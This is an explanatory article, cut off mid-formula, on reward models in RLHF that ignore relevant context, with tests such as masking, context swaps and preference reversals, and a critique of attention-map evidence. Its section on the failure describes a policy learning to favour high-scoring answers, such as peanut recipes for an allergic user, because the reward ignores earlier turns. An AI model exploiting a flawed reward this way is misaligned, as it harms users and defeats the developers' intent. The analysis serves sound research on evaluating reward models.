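# Reward models that ignore the context needed to judge a response: causes and remedies

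## What a reward model reads and how it scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response is for a given context. Developers of language models use these scores as a stand-in for human judgment because people cannot grade every response a language model writes during training. The context is everything the reward model receives before the response: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, and the current request. Many papers call this "the prompt". Whether a response is good often depends on a detail in the context, but many reward models give much the same score even when that detail changes.

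The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two more uses, selecting fine-tuning data by reward and ranking several outputs when the model is in use. The simplest form of ranking is best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N responses to the same context and the user sees only the one with the highest reward.

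### Preference pairs

Reward models learn from comparisons called preference pairs. Each pair consists of one context and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response).

In an invented example, a user mentions a peanut allergy while chatting about restaurants, and three turns later she asks for a quick noodle dinner. One response is a detailed recipe for peanut satay noodles, with timings and serving tips. The other is a plainer recipe for sesame noodles, without peanuts. A careful labeller chooses the sesame noodles, but would choose the satay if shown only the two recipes.

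Labellers often rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, they ranked four to nine responses per context, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Each ranking breaks down into 6 to 36 pairs. The labels are opinions, and sometimes careless ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A labeller who skims the early turns may also pick the satay, which trains the reward model to ignore the allergy.

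### From a conversation to one number

The usual kind of reward model is discriminative, meaning it outputs a single number rather than text. To score the satay recipe, software first converts the conversation into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special tokens marking where each turn starts and stops. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the layout as a start token, the context, an end token, the response, and a final end token. The model processes the sesame recipe separately, preceded by the same context.

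A decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind most chat models, then processes the sequence. It holds a vector for each token, the token's state, and updates all the states layer by layer. At the top, a linear layer multiplies the last token's state $h_{\text{last}}$ by a learned vector of weights $w$ and adds a constant:

$$r(x, y) = w^{\top} h_{\text{last}}(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ the response and $r$ the reward. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal states into predictions of the next token. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes converting such a model into a reward model by replacing that layer with one that outputs a single number.

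The reward is therefore computed from the output at the last token. In the standard design, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, training and scoring both discard the outputs at every other position. The allergy can affect the reward only if information about it reaches the last token's final state. In the reward model in *OR Else* (2026), built on a Llama model with one billion parameters, that state consists of 2,048 numbers, which must represent whatever the model makes of the conversation and the recipe together. Unlike the standard design, this model has a small two-layer network on top and trains only that network, leaving the transformer underneath frozen. Such a reward model can learn to make better use of what the transformer already provides, but it cannot learn a new way of reading the context.

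A reward model's length limit can also remove context it needs. The reward model in *OR Else* handles sequences of at most 512 tokens and truncates longer ones. The InstructGPT team filtered out prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens. If truncation removes the turn that mentions the allergy, the reward model's score can't reflect it, however well the model was trained.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

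Training has to turn "the sesame noodles are better" into a signal that changes the model's parameters. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model for this, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It converts the difference between two rewards into a probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

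The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose that early in training the model gives the satay a reward of 2.0 and the sesame noodles, which the labeller chose, 0.5. The chosen response trails by 1.5, and the sigmoid of −1.5 is 0.18, so the model gives the labeller's choice an 18% chance of winning. The loss is 1.70. If training reverses the two rewards, the probability rises to 82% and the loss falls to 0.20. The table adds two more cases. Its last column shows the size of the loss's slope with respect to the reward difference, which determines how strongly this pair affects the parameter update.

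| Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Probability of the chosen response | Loss | Pull on the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The pull is larger for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round than for pairs that it scores alike, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is slightly off in describing it as largest for pairs scored alike. The pull vanishes once the model is confident and right, whatever the reason for its confidence. A model that ranks a pair correctly because one response is longer gets as little correction as one that took account of the allergy.

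The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls reward-model training logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to both noodle rewards leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and zero can lie in a different place for each context. A reward of 2.0 in two different conversations need not mean equal quality. Training does determine the reward gap, which is the reward of one response minus that of another under the same context.

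### Attention, and what the last token can read

Information moves from one token to another through attention. In each layer, the model computes three vectors from every token's state: a query, a key and a value. In the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the model takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is an attention score, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts a token's scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

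$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Token $i$ then takes in the values of the other tokens in proportion to the weights $a_{ij}$. Each layer of a transformer runs several of these operations in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

Scores and weights are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for some of the proposed remedies. If a token can read three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising all three scores by 5 leaves the weights unchanged. A token can gain weight only if others lose it. Researchers use the terms loosely. Dou and colleagues, for example, define an "attention score" as the raw product, before softmax, but use the same name for the normalised values in their plots.

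A decoder-only transformer also applies a causal mask, which gives later tokens a weight of zero, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The last token can therefore attend to the whole sequence, including the allergy turn. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, writes that one-way attention prevents interaction with preceding tokens. Taken literally, this is backwards, because the mask blocks only later tokens. A reward model that neglects the allergy is failing to use information it has access to.

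The mask does, however, prevent context tokens from attending to the response that follows them, so the states over the allergy turn are the same whether satay or sesame noodles follow. The model can compare the recipe with the allergy only at the response tokens or at the last token, and either is possible. For example, the "peanut butter" tokens in the satay recipe can attend to the allergy turn, and the last token can pick up the conflict from them while giving the allergy turn little weight itself. A small attention weight from the last token to a segment is therefore weak evidence that the segment has no effect on the reward.

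### Judges that write

A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that keeps its ability to write and uses it to evaluate responses. Under the instructions that Lambert reprints from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, the judge must compare two answers, briefly explain the comparison, disregard their order and length, and end with a verdict for one answer or a tie. Some judges rate a single response instead. Others write no explanation, and developers take the score from the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict's token. Zhong and colleagues also classify this method as generative.

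*Omni-Reward* (2025) includes both designs. Its discriminative model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its generative model writes an explanation and then a preference, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the preference matches the label.

A judge and a discriminative model differ in two ways that affect their use of context. A judge that compares two responses reads them in one sequence, whereas Zang points out that a discriminative model encodes them separately, so tokens in one response cannot attend to tokens in the other. A judge can also write "the user is allergic to peanuts" before it decides. The verdict tokens can then attend to that sentence nearby, and a person auditing the judge can read it too. A discriminative model returns only a score, such as 2.0, without reasons. It needs less computation, however, because it makes one pass through the network, while a judge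 needs a further step for every token it writes. A judge may still leave out the allergy, and then it can be as wrong as any other reward model.

### The failure

Suppose the user in the noodle conversation had said she loves peanuts instead of saying she is allergic to them, with the request and the two recipes unchanged. The satay would then be the better answer, so the correct reward gap between the recipes would change sign. If a reward model gives the satay 2.4 and the sesame noodles 1.9 in both conversations, it shows the simplest form of the failure. Its rewards stay the same even though a segment of the context that the correct rewards depend on has changed.

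A segment is any contiguous piece of the context, such as a sentence, a turn or one of ten equal slices. A segment is relevant if its content affects which response is better. If the edit had changed only the user's name, an unchanged gap would have been correct.

It is safer to define this using gaps between rewards than single rewards, because the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the rewards, which can differ between contexts. When the context mentions the allergy, a model could lower both recipes' rewards by a full point and still rank the satay first, which would be just as dangerous as if the rewards hadn't changed.

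Dou and colleagues report this failure in a model trained on a public dialogue dataset and describe two forms, which they call insufficient and distracted attention to the context. In the first, the model makes too little use of the context as a whole. If the entire noodle conversation is replaced with one about pasta, the gap between the two recipes' scores barely changes. In the second, the model uses the wrong segments of the context. It might favour the faster recipe because the last request contains the word "quick", while the allergy mentioned three turns earlier has no effect. This form is harder to detect because the model still responds to some edits to the context. One model can have both forms. Dou and colleagues describe them by where attention goes, but the reward is a better measure because it is used to train the policy.

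A policy trained on such rewards learns to write whatever scores well across conversations. In the example, the satay scores half a point higher than the sesame noodles whether the user is allergic to peanuts or loves them, so reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward satay for both users. The policy may have learned in previous training to check earlier turns, but checking them does not raise the reward, and it lowers the reward when it leads to a plainer recipe.

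Best-of-N selection causes this harm without any training. Suppose the policy writes a safe recipe 60% of the time and a peanut recipe 40% of the time, and the reward model scores every peanut recipe above every safe one. With four responses to choose from, the allergic user gets a safe recipe only if all four are safe, which happens 13% of the time. Her chance of getting a peanut recipe therefore rises from 40% with one response to 87% with four.

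## Tests that change or remove the context

Researchers can check whether a reward model uses a relevant segment of the context without looking inside the model. They keep the responses fixed, change the context, and compare the rewards before and after. The comparison is useful only if they know how the correct rewards would change.

These tests mostly check for a response-only shortcut, a rule that predicts the preferred response from the responses alone, such as choosing the longer one. If a reward model relied entirely on such a rule, the reward gap between two responses would be the same in every context.

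### Removing the start of a conversation

Dou and colleagues trained a reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 161,000 training pairs of dialogue responses covering helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested it on validation pairs, removing more and more of the context from the start of the conversation. With the full context, the model gave the higher reward to the chosen response in 72.0% of pairs. Accuracy was 71.88% with half of the context tokens removed, 68.48% with 90% removed and 61.84% with 97% removed. Since guessing would give 50%, the model kept 84% of its advantage over guessing with only a tenth of the context. They conclude that the model had learned to judge mainly by the response.

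However, the remaining tenth is the end of the conversation, which usually contains the current request. In a 300-token conversation, it is 30 tokens, enough for a whole sentence asking for a quick noodle dinner. The last 3% is nine tokens, which may cut that sentence in half. Shortening the context from the last 10% to the last 3% lowers the model's accuracy by 6.64 points, nearly twice the drop from removing the first 90%, so the model does use the end of the context. Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, mark the relevant tenths of longer HH-RLHF contexts, and these were also disproportionately toward the end. So even a model that used every relevant segment might lose little accuracy when the first 90% is removed.

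In the noodle conversation, a sound model would correctly choose the sesame recipe when given the whole conversation, but would wrongly choose the satay once masking removed the allergy turn. How much accuracy a sound model should lose therefore depends on how many such pairs the dataset contains, which can't be determined from the masking results alone. Researchers could investigate this by giving people the same truncated conversations. If people also agreed with the labels on about 68% of pairs, the small drop would be a property of HH-RLHF and not a fault in the model. Researchers could also use labels like GPT-4o's to restrict the test to pairs whose relevant segments all lie in the removed part.

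Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. A fall of 3.5 points could mean that 3.5% of pairs went from right to wrong, or that 13.5% did while 10% went from wrong to right. In the second case, the early context would affect almost a quarter of the model's choices. Counting the pairs on which the choice changes would distinguish the two cases.

### Removing or replacing the question in mathematics

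Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can change the question and measure whether a reward model still picks correct solutions. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on four public reward models. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and are typically trained on solutions marked right or wrong rather than on preference pairs. Three of the four are process reward models, which score every step of a solution, and Xu and colleagues used the score of the final step. The fourth is an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution.

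Their first experiment measured how much the reward changed when they deleted part of the input. They sampled 32 solutions for each question and removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Removing the question generally changed the reward least, and removing everything except the final answer changed it most. The smaller Skywork model's ranking of the solutions also changed least when the question was missing.

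They then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the selected solution was correct, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and the Llama models chose among eight from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In the last column, the reward model received each solution with a question from a different problem.

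| Reward model | No reward model | Original question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the reward models perform only slightly worse without the question, and infer that the scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem. The loss looks small partly because the Skywork models add little even with the question. Selection with the 1.5B model adds only 2.1 points, and removing the question reduces that gain by 0.4. The Llama outcome model adds 10.4 points and loses 3.0 without the question. As a share of the original gain, the losses are about 19% for the Skywork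 model and 29% for the Llama model.

A sound reward model could also perform fairly well without the question. A worked solution often repeats the quantities in the problem and states what it is calculating, so much of the question's content remains after the question is deleted. The candidates were also all attempts at the same problem. A person marking them without the question could still find arithmetic slips and contradictions, but could not tell when an otherwise flawless solution had misread the problem.

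Substituting a wrong question is a better test because models that ignore the question should give different results from models that use it. A model that ignored the question would select the same solutions as before and keep its full benefit. For a sound model, nearly all the candidates would now be wrong answers, with little reason to prefer any of them, so its selections should be about as accurate as using no reward model. Both Llama models fall to that level or slightly below, and the larger Skywork model falls nearly to it. (The paper's 64.7 is slightly high, as the four benchmark scores behind it average 64.5.) Only the smaller Skywork model keeps about half of its benefit, which is evidence that it relies partly on a shortcut that uses the response alone.

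Three of the four models therefore perform fairly well when the question is missing but depend on it heavily when it is present. This also weakens masking results as evidence that a model ignores the context, since a model that performs well without the context may still use it when it is available.

Xu and colleagues also kept the question but replaced its numbers with random ones. This shifted the smaller Skywork model's rewards more than any other change to the question, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They treat this as a sign that the model checks for consistency. But a correct solution to the original problem is usually wrong once the numbers change, so a sound model should give it a much lower reward. Their measure, the absolute size of the change, doesn't show whether the rewards rose or fell. A completely different question shifted the rewards less than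 new numbers did, which is odder, because a correct solution to the original problem is at least as wrong for an unrelated one.

### Swapping in other contexts

Open-ended conversation has no answer key, but researchers can still replace the context. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, this way on two of its training datasets. They computed the reward gap between the two responses in each pair under the pair's own context, and again under contexts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under the random contexts stayed centred on their original values.

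Mao and colleagues regard the swapped combinations as meaningful queries on which such a model can give wrong preferences. For most random swaps, the right preference is hard to determine. If the user asks how photosynthesis works, recipes for satay noodles and sesame noodles are equally useless. The correct reward gap might be zero or might reflect some remaining difference, such as one recipe being garbled. No labeller has compared the two recipes as answers to that question, so nobody can count the model's errors.

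Labellers picked the chosen response because it suited its own context, so if suitability contributed much to the rewards, the gap should usually be larger under that context than under a random one. It stays about the same, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the responses themselves. Some of this is legitimate, since a truthful and complete response is better than a false or truncated one in almost any conversation.

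The result may not hold for held-out pairs, because the model had already trained on these pairs and may have memorised which responses were chosen. The mean gap also doesn't show how much the gap varies between contexts. A mean of 2 could mean a gap of 2 under every context, or 5 under half of them and −1 under the other half. Mao and colleagues plot the standard deviation alongside the mean, but they base their argument on the mean.

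*Poolwise* (2026) sets out a finer protocol, with several kinds of replacement that differ in how closely they resemble the original context. Each response receives a score under:

- four random contexts, and four more whose length is within 10% of the original's
- the four nearest contexts, judged by shared distinctive words or by a numerical representation of meaning
- three related contexts that ask for something else
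- three paraphrases of the original
- one fixed, generic instruction

Comparing these scores can separate explanations that a random swap cannot distinguish. A paraphrase should not change the reward, so any change it causes is noise, and the effects of the other replacements are meaningful only if they are larger. The length-matched contexts show whether a lower reward comes from unrelated content or from a change in input length. The related tasks are probably the most informative. If the original request was for a noodle recipe and the replacement asks for the history of noodles, a reward model that only matched topics would still reward the recipe highly, although it would penalise the same recipe after a question about photosynthesis. A sound model would lower the reward in both cases.

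*Poolwise* also reverses the procedure by pairing every context with one generic reply. This measures how much the context alone raises or lowers rewards, which matters for any test that compares the same response's reward in two contexts.

### Editing a conversation by hand

An edit can change just one relevant detail and leave the rest of the conversation natural. In one example from Dou and colleagues, a user who is planning a plant-based diet asks for tips on making the switch. Their HH-RLHF model gives a reward of 3.06 to a response that recommends preparing meals ahead, trying new recipes, eating a variety of foods and perhaps consulting a nutritionist. In the edited version, the user has ethical and environmental reasons for the diet and asks how else to reduce their environmental impact. The same response no longer addresses the question, but its reward only falls to 2.91. A model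 that they trained to attend to relevant segments lowers the response's reward from 2.89 to 1.57.

A single response can't confirm this apparent failure, because the overall level of the rewards can differ between contexts. If the edit raised every response's reward by two points, 2.91 would be a poor score in the edited conversation. The test needs a second response, such as one that suggests flying less and insulating the house. If the diet advice still scored higher than that after the edit, the model would be ranking the wrong answer first, whatever the overall level of its rewards.

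In the second example, the user says early on that the laptop is mainly for work and browsing, and at the end asks for a few laptops suited to everyday office work. The response lists three gaming laptops and gets a reward of 1.52. When the edit shortens the last request to ask only for a few more laptops, the reward rises to 2.36. Dou and colleagues call this unreasonable because the response is still unsuitable.

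They describe the edited request as asking for more lightweight laptops, but it doesn't mention weight. The edit removes the words "everyday office work" from the last turn. Gaming laptops conflict less with this vaguer request, so a higher reward would make sense if the request were the whole context. But the earlier turn about work and browsing is still there and should keep the reward low. The most natural reading is that the model responded to the current request and made too little use of the earlier turn, much as it might respond to the word "quick" and ignore the allergy.

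Replacing the last request in the diet dialogue changed the reward by only 0.15, but shortening it in the laptop dialogue changed the reward by 0.84. Hand-picked examples like these show that a failure can happen and roughly what it looks like, but not how often it happens.

### Reversing the correct preference

The cleanest test uses the same two responses in two contexts, where one response is better in the first context and the other is better in the second. A sound model would change its choice every time. The RPR dataset contains such cases, built by changing the scenario around a question until the correct preference reverses. Dou and colleagues ran their HH-RLHF model on the RPR test set and found that it kept its original preference in 81% of cases.

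In this test, the context matters in every case by construction, so keeping the same choice is necessarily wrong in one of the two scenarios. A small drop after masking could be due to a dataset in which the context rarely matters, but this result can't be. A model that chose at random in each scenario would keep its choice only half the time, so 81% is worse than chance and indicates a stable preference for one of the responses.

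Ordinary accuracy would make the same behaviour look much better. If $k$ is the share of cases in which the model keeps its choice, and every change it makes is in the right direction, then its accuracy over the individual scenarios is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}k + (1 - k) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}k$$

With $k = 0.81$ this is 59.5%. A model that always made the same choice in both scenarios would still get 50%, because each choice is right in one of the two. Reversal results are therefore easier to interpret when a case counts as correct only if the model chooses correctly in both scenarios.

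The 81% figure does not establish the cause. RPR is out-of-distribution for this model, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data, HH-RLHF. The model may have had little practice judging responses against a stated scenario, and it could take the scenario into account but give it too little weight. If the reward gap fell from 1.5 to 0.2 when the scenario changed, the model would count as having kept its preference, even though the context had a large effect. Reporting the gaps as well as the choices would distinguish this case from one where the gap stayed the same. The result also comes from one model trained on one dataset, so 81% is not an estimate for reward models in general.

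Researchers can also build reversals easily by adding an instruction. For a training experiment, Mao and colleagues copied half of the pairs in SHP, a public preference dataset from Stanford, reversing each copy's label and adding a sentence to its context. The added sentence was an instruction to respond as briefly as possible if the longer response had originally won, and at the greatest possible length otherwise. The right answer is fairly certain, but a model can find it from the added sentence and the two lengths, without using the rest of the conversation. A test set made this way would show that a model can follow a conspicuous instruction, which is much weaker evidence than showing that it notices an allergy.

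*RMGAP* (2026) extends reversal to four responses per instance, each in a different style, and tests newer reward models. A language model writes a separate user request to suit each response. In one example, a terse, formal response about "armed robbery" goes with a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. The benchmark adds two paraphrases of every request to check that a model's preference does not depend on the exact wording.

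| Kind of request | Older Skywork model (Llama, 8B) | Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | Skywork V2 (Qwen3, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 66.85 | 71.03 | 73.10 |
| Writing | 63.49 | 65.68 | 67.69 |
| Reasoning | 61.88 | 63.78 | 65.85 |
| Safety | 66.43 | 71.48 | 73.24 |
| Average | 64.66 | 67.99 | 69.97 |

A model that ignored the request would rank the same response first all four times. It would be right 25% of the time if the matching response has to rank first of four, and 50% of the time if each comparison involves only one rival. All three models score above 50%, so they use the request to some extent. Between Skywork generations, the score for Llama models of the same size rose from 64.66 to 67.99, with the largest gain in safety and the smallest in reasoning. Even the best of the three models gets about 30% wrong, although the requests were written to make the preferred style explicit.

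These scores may also overstate the models' ability to use context. The language model that wrote each request was given all four responses, so a request may share words with the response it is meant to favour, and a reward model could find the match from vocabulary alone. The deciding information is also in the current request, the part of the context that Dou and colleagues' model used most in the masking test, so a reward model could do well on *RMGAP* and still score highly a response that recommends peanut noodles to someone who mentioned an allergy three turns earlier.

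## What attention maps of reward models show

An attention map shows how a transformer spreads its attention weights over the input. In a reward model, the last token's weights are the most interesting because that token's final state determines the reward. Researchers who suspected that reward models neglect the context have therefore measured how much of the last token's attention goes to the context, and some have concluded that too little does.

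### Where the last token's attention goes

Dou and colleagues divided each HH-RLHF validation context into five equal segments and averaged their reward model's attention weights over groups of four layers. In the table below, the context column sums the weights for the five segments. The separator is the end token between the context and the response.

| Layers | Start token | Separator | Context | Response |
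|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5–8 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 9–12 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 13–16 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 17–20 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 21–24 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 25–28 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Dou and colleagues correctly conclude that the model gives much attention to special tokens, which take between 60% and 89% of the weight. The context gets at least as much weight as the response in six of the seven groups, although they conclude that the model gives some attention to the response and only a little to the context. The context is clearly ahead in four groups, and the other three are too close to call because each context figure is the sum of five rounded numbers. In the paper's second map, made on the RMB benchmark, the context gets at least as much weight as the response in seven of eight groups,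 although four of those are ties.

Their reading is more defensible if attention is compared per token. Averaged over the seven groups, the context gets 15% of the weight and the response 10%. If the context were three times as long as the response, a typical context token would get about half as much weight as a typical response token. But nobody knows how much weight a sound model would give a typical context token. Most tokens in a long conversation are irrelevant to which noodle recipe is better, so a model that attended strongly to the allergy turn and skipped the rest could also have a low average weight per context token.

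The last fifth of the context gets about twice as much attention weight as the average of the other four fifths. This fits the masking test, in which the end of the conversation affected accuracy most.

The number of layers is also inconsistent. Dou and colleagues say they ran all their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but the map in the table stops at layer 28. Either it omits the top four layers or it comes from a different model. An omission would matter because the response's share is highest in the last group shown and could have kept rising in the layers above. The RMB map has 32 layers, and in its top group the response gets 11% and the context 14%.

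### Correct and incorrect judgements

If neglecting the context causes errors, the model should attend to it less when it chooses the wrong response. Dou and colleagues report this pattern on RMB. They divided each context into ten segments and mapped attention separately for correct and incorrect choices.

The maps can't support that claim. Each row of both maps sums to about one within the context, so the values show how attention is divided among the context's ten segments, not how much attention the context receives overall. A model that gave the context 30% of its attention in correct cases and 5% in incorrect ones could produce the same two maps as a model that gave it 15% in both.

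The maps differ between correct and incorrect cases. In layers 5–8, the first two segments get 37% of the attention on the context in correct cases and 16% in incorrect ones, while the last segment gets 13% and 23%. In layers 21–24, the sixth segment gets 19% in correct cases and 9% in incorrect ones, but the last segment's shares are almost equal. This is compatible with errors coming from too much attention to the end of the conversation. However, the maps don't mark which segments were relevant, so they don't show whether the extra attention on early segments fell on anything useful.

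The two maps also average over different conversations. The standard reward model in the paper gets 67% of RMB's harmlessness pairs right but 56% of its helpfulness pairs, so harmlessness pairs make up a larger share of the correct group than of the incorrect group. If important content appears in different places in conversations about harmful requests, the maps would differ even if attention did not affect accuracy.

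Zang made a similar comparison with a Llama 3 reward model, also trained on HH-RLHF. He divided each combined sequence of context and response into ten stages and plotted the attention accumulated up to each stage. The total grew fairly steadily in correct decisions but jumped in the later stages in failed ones. He infers that the model fails when it concentrates on later tokens and loses information from earlier ones.

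The stages don't line up with the boundary between context and response, which makes the curves hard to interpret. The response might fill the last two stages of one sequence and the last six of another. If failed pairs tended to have shorter responses, their curves could rise later even if the split of attention between context and response were the same.

The same problem affects Zang's masking test. He removed stages from the front of the sequence, and accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the sequence was gone, then dropped sharply. If a sequence has 240 context tokens and 60 response tokens, removing 80% deletes exactly the context, but if it has 100 context tokens and 200 response tokens, removing 80% also deletes 140 tokens of the response. The sharp drop may come from losing the current request, the response or both, so it is much weaker evidence about the context than a test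 that leaves the response whole.

Zang also shows token-level maps for a complaint about a delayed parcel. The map for a reward model that chose correctly has large negative values between conflicting words in the two replies, such as "expedited" and "wait", while the map for a model that chose wrongly has no such contrast. These values can't be the attention weights that produced the rewards, because softmax weights are never negative and a discriminative model has no attention between the two replies. They must come from a comparison that Zang computed afterwards. They may still reveal something about how the model represents the words, but the example covers only one case and two models.

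### Attention sinks

The start token gets large weights for reasons that have little to do with reward models. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, a 2023 paper, introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the two lowest layers.

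Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common attention sinks are among attention heads, the parallel attention operations in each layer. They count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99.0% of heads meet that threshold, as do 98.9% in the chat version. Even with random tokens as input, 91% of the base model's heads meet it. Sinks appear during pretraining, and instruction tuning barely changes them. A reward model built on Llama therefore probably has sinks before preference training begins, and the 33% to 49% of attention that Dou and colleagues measured on the start token is unremarkable.

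Sinks arise at least partly because softmax weights must sum to one. A head that responds to a particular pattern must still put its weight somewhere when the pattern is absent. When Gu and colleagues trained small models with a form of attention whose weights don't have to sum to one, sinks did not emerge. They also found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than average, so a head can give that token most of the weight and add almost nothing to the reading token's state.

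*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention to the first token is useful because it limits how much information mixes between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' states alike. In Google's Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the other tokens' states when the start token had been removed. One head in that model attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and to the start token otherwise. The paper also reports that in the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the start token.

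So a token's attention weight is a poor measure of its contribution, which also depends on its value vector. Suppose the start token has a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.1, and the allergy turn has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4. The start token then contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the allergy turn one of length 0.20, although the start token gets sixteen times as much attention.

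The separator is harder to interpret. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the causal mask keeps the first token from taking in information from any other token. Its state is therefore the same in every conversation that begins with the same start token, and it can't carry information about an allergy. But the separator comes after the context and can attend to all of it. It receives 27% to 40% of the last token's attention weight. It might be a second sink or a main route by which the context reaches the reward, and the attention map would look the same in both cases. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, mentions recent work arguing that sinks can hold global information about the input and shape what the model writes. That is at least possible for a sink that comes late in the sequence.

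This would be easy to test by replacing the separator's state with its state after a different conversation, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reward gap changes. If it did, it would be a mistake to count attention to the separator as wasted on a special token.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights reveal what a model relies on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks. They found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different attention distributions could lead to equivalent predictions. If many attention maps are compatible with the same output, the model's actual map is a weak explanation of that output.

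Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one. They also argued that a test should involve the whole model, since attention weights are learned together with the rest of it. They proposed four tests, including comparing the weights with uniform ones, checking how much they vary between training runs, and training a model from the start to have different attention. They found alternative attention distributions, but these performed poorly in a simple diagnostic that used the weights from trained models. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded from this that the earlier results had not disproved attention's usefulness.

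*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to find out which input tokens matter when other methods exist for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

Much of this exchange concerned recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and typically had a single attention layer near the output. There is more reason to be cautious about a transformer's attention maps, because the last token can also get information about the allergy indirectly, through the "peanut butter" tokens.

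More recent evidence supports a middle position. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) cites interventions on individual heads to argue that attention patterns show only part of the computation. That seems right for single heads, but averages over many heads can also hide the heads that matter. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) shows this in language models whose prompt contains an empty block that switches off step-by-step reasoning. About 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads per model give it at least 10%. Yet blocking all attention to it had almost the same effect as deleting it from the prompt.

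Each cell in Dou and colleagues' maps averages the attention of 128 heads, from four layers of 32 heads each. If one head put half of its attention on the allergy turn and the others put none there, the average would be 0.004, which rounds to 0.00. A near-zero cell therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the segment.

### Stronger checks on what affects the reward

The most direct alternative is to delete a segment and recompute the rewards. For a segment $S$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the effect on the reward gap is

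$$\Delta_S = \big[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big] - \big[r(x_{\setminus S}, y_1) - r(x_{\setminus S}, y_2)\big]$$

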